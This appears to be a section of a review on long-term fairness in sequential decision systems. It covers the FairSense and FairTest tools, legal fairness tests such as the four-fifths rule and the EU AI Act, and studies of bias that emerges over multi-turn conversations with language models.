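### Simulating a system before anyone uses it

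She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, present one such program, which they call a prototype. It helps developers find out which choices matter most for long-term fairness. The developer describes the system, the population and how decisions might change that population, and lists possible values for anything uncertain. FairSense then works as follows:

- It simulates each combination of values repeatedly, until the average result is stable.
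- It measures how far unfairness rises above its level at the first step.
- It fits a regression that shows how much of the variation each setting explains, alone or together with another.

She and colleagues applied it to three systems.

| System | Combinations | Average change in unfairness by the last step | Most influential setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, Black and White applicants | 768 | Up 3.2% | Whether the lender maximises profit or enforces equal opportunity (77% of variation) |
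| Opioid risk scores, men and women | 168 | From 0.25% to 2.86% | Type of prediction model (97%) |
| Police patrols across districts | 105 | From 0.74% to 21.5% | Share of crimes police discover outside predicted hotspots (69%) |

The rows use different unfairness measures, so they can't be compared with each other. Within each row, one setting accounts for most of the variation, so a developer can look at that setting first. Developers also don't need to run FairSense on every combination of settings. For lending, 33 combinations that covered every pair of values took six minutes and ranked the settings similarly to all 768, which took 2.3 hours.

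In the lending simulation, the lender that maximised profit scored as fairer in the long run than the one that enforced equal opportunity. This result depends on the fairness measure, which is the largest gap in approval rates at any step minus the gap at the first step. A lender whose gap starts at 20 percentage points and peaks at 22 scores 2, while one whose gap starts at 2 and peaks at 10 scores 8. The first counts as fairer, although its gap is larger throughout. The measure also compares approval rates among all applicants, while equal opportunity compares them only among those who would repay.

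She and her colleagues didn't check the simulations against real outcomes, arguing that running a system under every combination of settings would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they compared their conclusions with those of earlier models. For lending, they used Liu and colleagues' model, so the agreement shows that two models built on similar assumptions produce similar results. For opioid scores, they found no earlier study of long-term fairness to compare with.

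### Searching for unfair episodes

FairSense tests a design, but a trained policy may still behave unfairly in situations that seldom came up during training. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for such cases in teams of agents that learn together. They measure how evenly the agents share the reward in one episode by Jain's index. If agent i receives a total of xᵢ and there are N agents, the index is

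(Σxᵢ)² / (N × Σxᵢ²)

With three agents, the index is 1 when rewards are equal, 0.67 when they are 3, 3 and 0, and 0.33 when one agent gets everything. An episode counts as a failure if the index is at or below a threshold, which Wang and Xie set at 0.67 or 0.80 depending on the task.

FairTest is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of recorded episodes and produces variants by changing the agents' positions and speeds partway through, or by joining the beginning of one episode to the end of another. It favours episodes that a trained predictor rates as likely to be unfair and those in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions, because a small disturbance can then change the outcome. The table gives the average number of failures per run for agents that learned independently. A second learning algorithm produced the same pattern.

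| Task for three agents | Random testing | Best earlier search method | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover three landmarks | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Collect food | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Chase a prey | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |

The comparison probably overstates FairTest's advantage. Wang and Xie gave every method a budget of 18,000 episodes per run, yet FairTest found more than 18,000 failures in the food task. Each of its three rounds also starts by running 7,500 candidate episodes, and the budget seems to exclude these 22,500 episodes. Most of FairTest's advantage came from screening candidates. Without screening, it found only 1,046 failures in the chase.

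The tool also differs from most of fair machine learning because it compares agents in a team, such as robots that share out work, rather than groups of people affected by their decisions. A lender's auditor couldn't simply replace the agents' rewards with two groups' benefits, because parity between groups concerns averages over many people and episodes, and a large gap in one episode may be due to chance.

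### Use on real people

Gajane and colleagues found that practical applications of fair reinforcement learning lagged behind the theory on discrimination between social groups. Most of the applications they found share out resources such as network capacity or video quality. They list three under the heading of societal fairness, but none of the three shows a fair sequential policy making decisions about people:

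- **Hiring:** In the study by Li and colleagues, the algorithms chose interviewees only on paper, from a firm's old records.
- **Vaccination:** A program learned to allocate vaccines in a simulated social network.
- **Face recognition:** Reinforcement learning adjusted the training of a face-recognition model to make it more even across races. The finished product was a supervised model.

Later work on lending and health care has also relied mainly on simulations and old records. One obstacle in critical fields is that a learner performs poorly at first, which Gajane and colleagues call a cold start.

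Supervised models, by contrast, already affect many people. Courts have used COMPAS, and many American prescription-monitoring programmes use NarxCare, which shows doctors and pharmacists patients' opioid risk scores. But these examples don't show that fair supervised learning is also widely used.

### What the law measures

Legal tests mostly fit single decisions. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), federal agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning the unequal effects of neutral practices.

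New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum that the tool must meet.

The four-fifths rule does not measure what happens to borrowers. If it applied to the three-round lending example, policy P would pass in every round, even though group B's mean score fell from 50 to 41. Policy Q would fail in the first round, with a ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and in the third, when group A's rate was 67% of group B's, but it would pass if an auditor pooled all three rounds.

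The European Union's AI Act (2024) addresses feedback loops in Article 15, which requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article gives no measure of a harmful feedback loop. It also doesn't cover a lender that trains a policy in a simulator and then stops training, even though that policy would still change the credit records of later applicants. The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025.

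### Language models over many turns

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. In 2024, Reuel and Ma identified three neglected questions about this process: whether the people giving feedback are representative, how to combine their conflicting preferences, and whether the finished model treats people fairly. One method they describe, MaxMin-RLHF, learns several reward models and raises the welfare of the worst-off group of users. They recommended testing it on real preferences because its evaluation had used synthetic ones.

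A conversation is also a sequence, because each answer affects the next question. Researchers have begun to test for bias over several turns, but the evidence is limited. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) tests single answers for political leaning and measures the share of socially biased answers at each turn of a conversation. Because the two tests cover different kinds of bias, comparing their results doesn't show whether the same bias grows from single answers to conversations.

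*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) made the conversations more realistic. Earlier tests fixed the user's questions in advance, but here another language model wrote each question in response to the previous answers, starting from one of 240 stereotypes that the tested model never saw directly. A language model then labelled each answer as biased or not. All six tested models gave some biased answers. Bias sometimes appeared only after several turns, or disappeared and came back, but it did not rise steadily from turn to turn.

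Every model showed less bias when asked single questions about the same kinds of stereotypes than in conversations. Part of that difference may arise because a conversation counts as biased if any answer in it is. If every answer had an independent 5% chance of being biased, 23% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one biased answer. The ranking of models also changed with the method. Olmo3-7B looked relatively biased on an earlier fixed-question test but less so on this one.

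Hida and colleagues compared the judge's assessments with those of three co-authors on 125 answers and found moderate agreement. Five of the six models had at most about 14 billion parameters, and all six are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The experiment didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training causes the bias. Like the 2025 work, it tests for biased statements and doesn't measure whether some groups of users get more out of a long conversation than others, as a test of return parity would have to.

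### How much of the lead comes from leaving feedback out

Fair supervised learning looks advanced partly because it addresses an easier problem. All three systems in FairSense are ordinary prediction systems, not trained by reinforcement learning, yet their unfairness grew because their decisions affected later data. An audit on the first day would have found almost no disparity in the opioid scores or the police patrols. Static methods also missed their targets, narrowly in Wen and colleagues' simulated bank and more seriously in Weber and colleagues' experiment with an invented delayed impact.

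Definitions of fairness in supervised learning are also still disputed. Gajane and colleagues collect objections to the two main kinds, group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness can miss unfairness to people with a particular combination of attributes, and checking every combination leaves very little data per group. Individual fairness relies on a similarity metric, but choosing the relevant features already requires a judgment about what is fair, so the definition is partly circular. The metric may also reflect the prejudices of whoever supplies it.

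Nashed and colleagues add that most formal definitions of fairness include only the person being judged. But a parole decision also affects the prisoner's children, and a hiring decision also affects the business owner. An MDP can represent these effects if the designer includes these people in the states and benefits, though the number of states then grows quickly.
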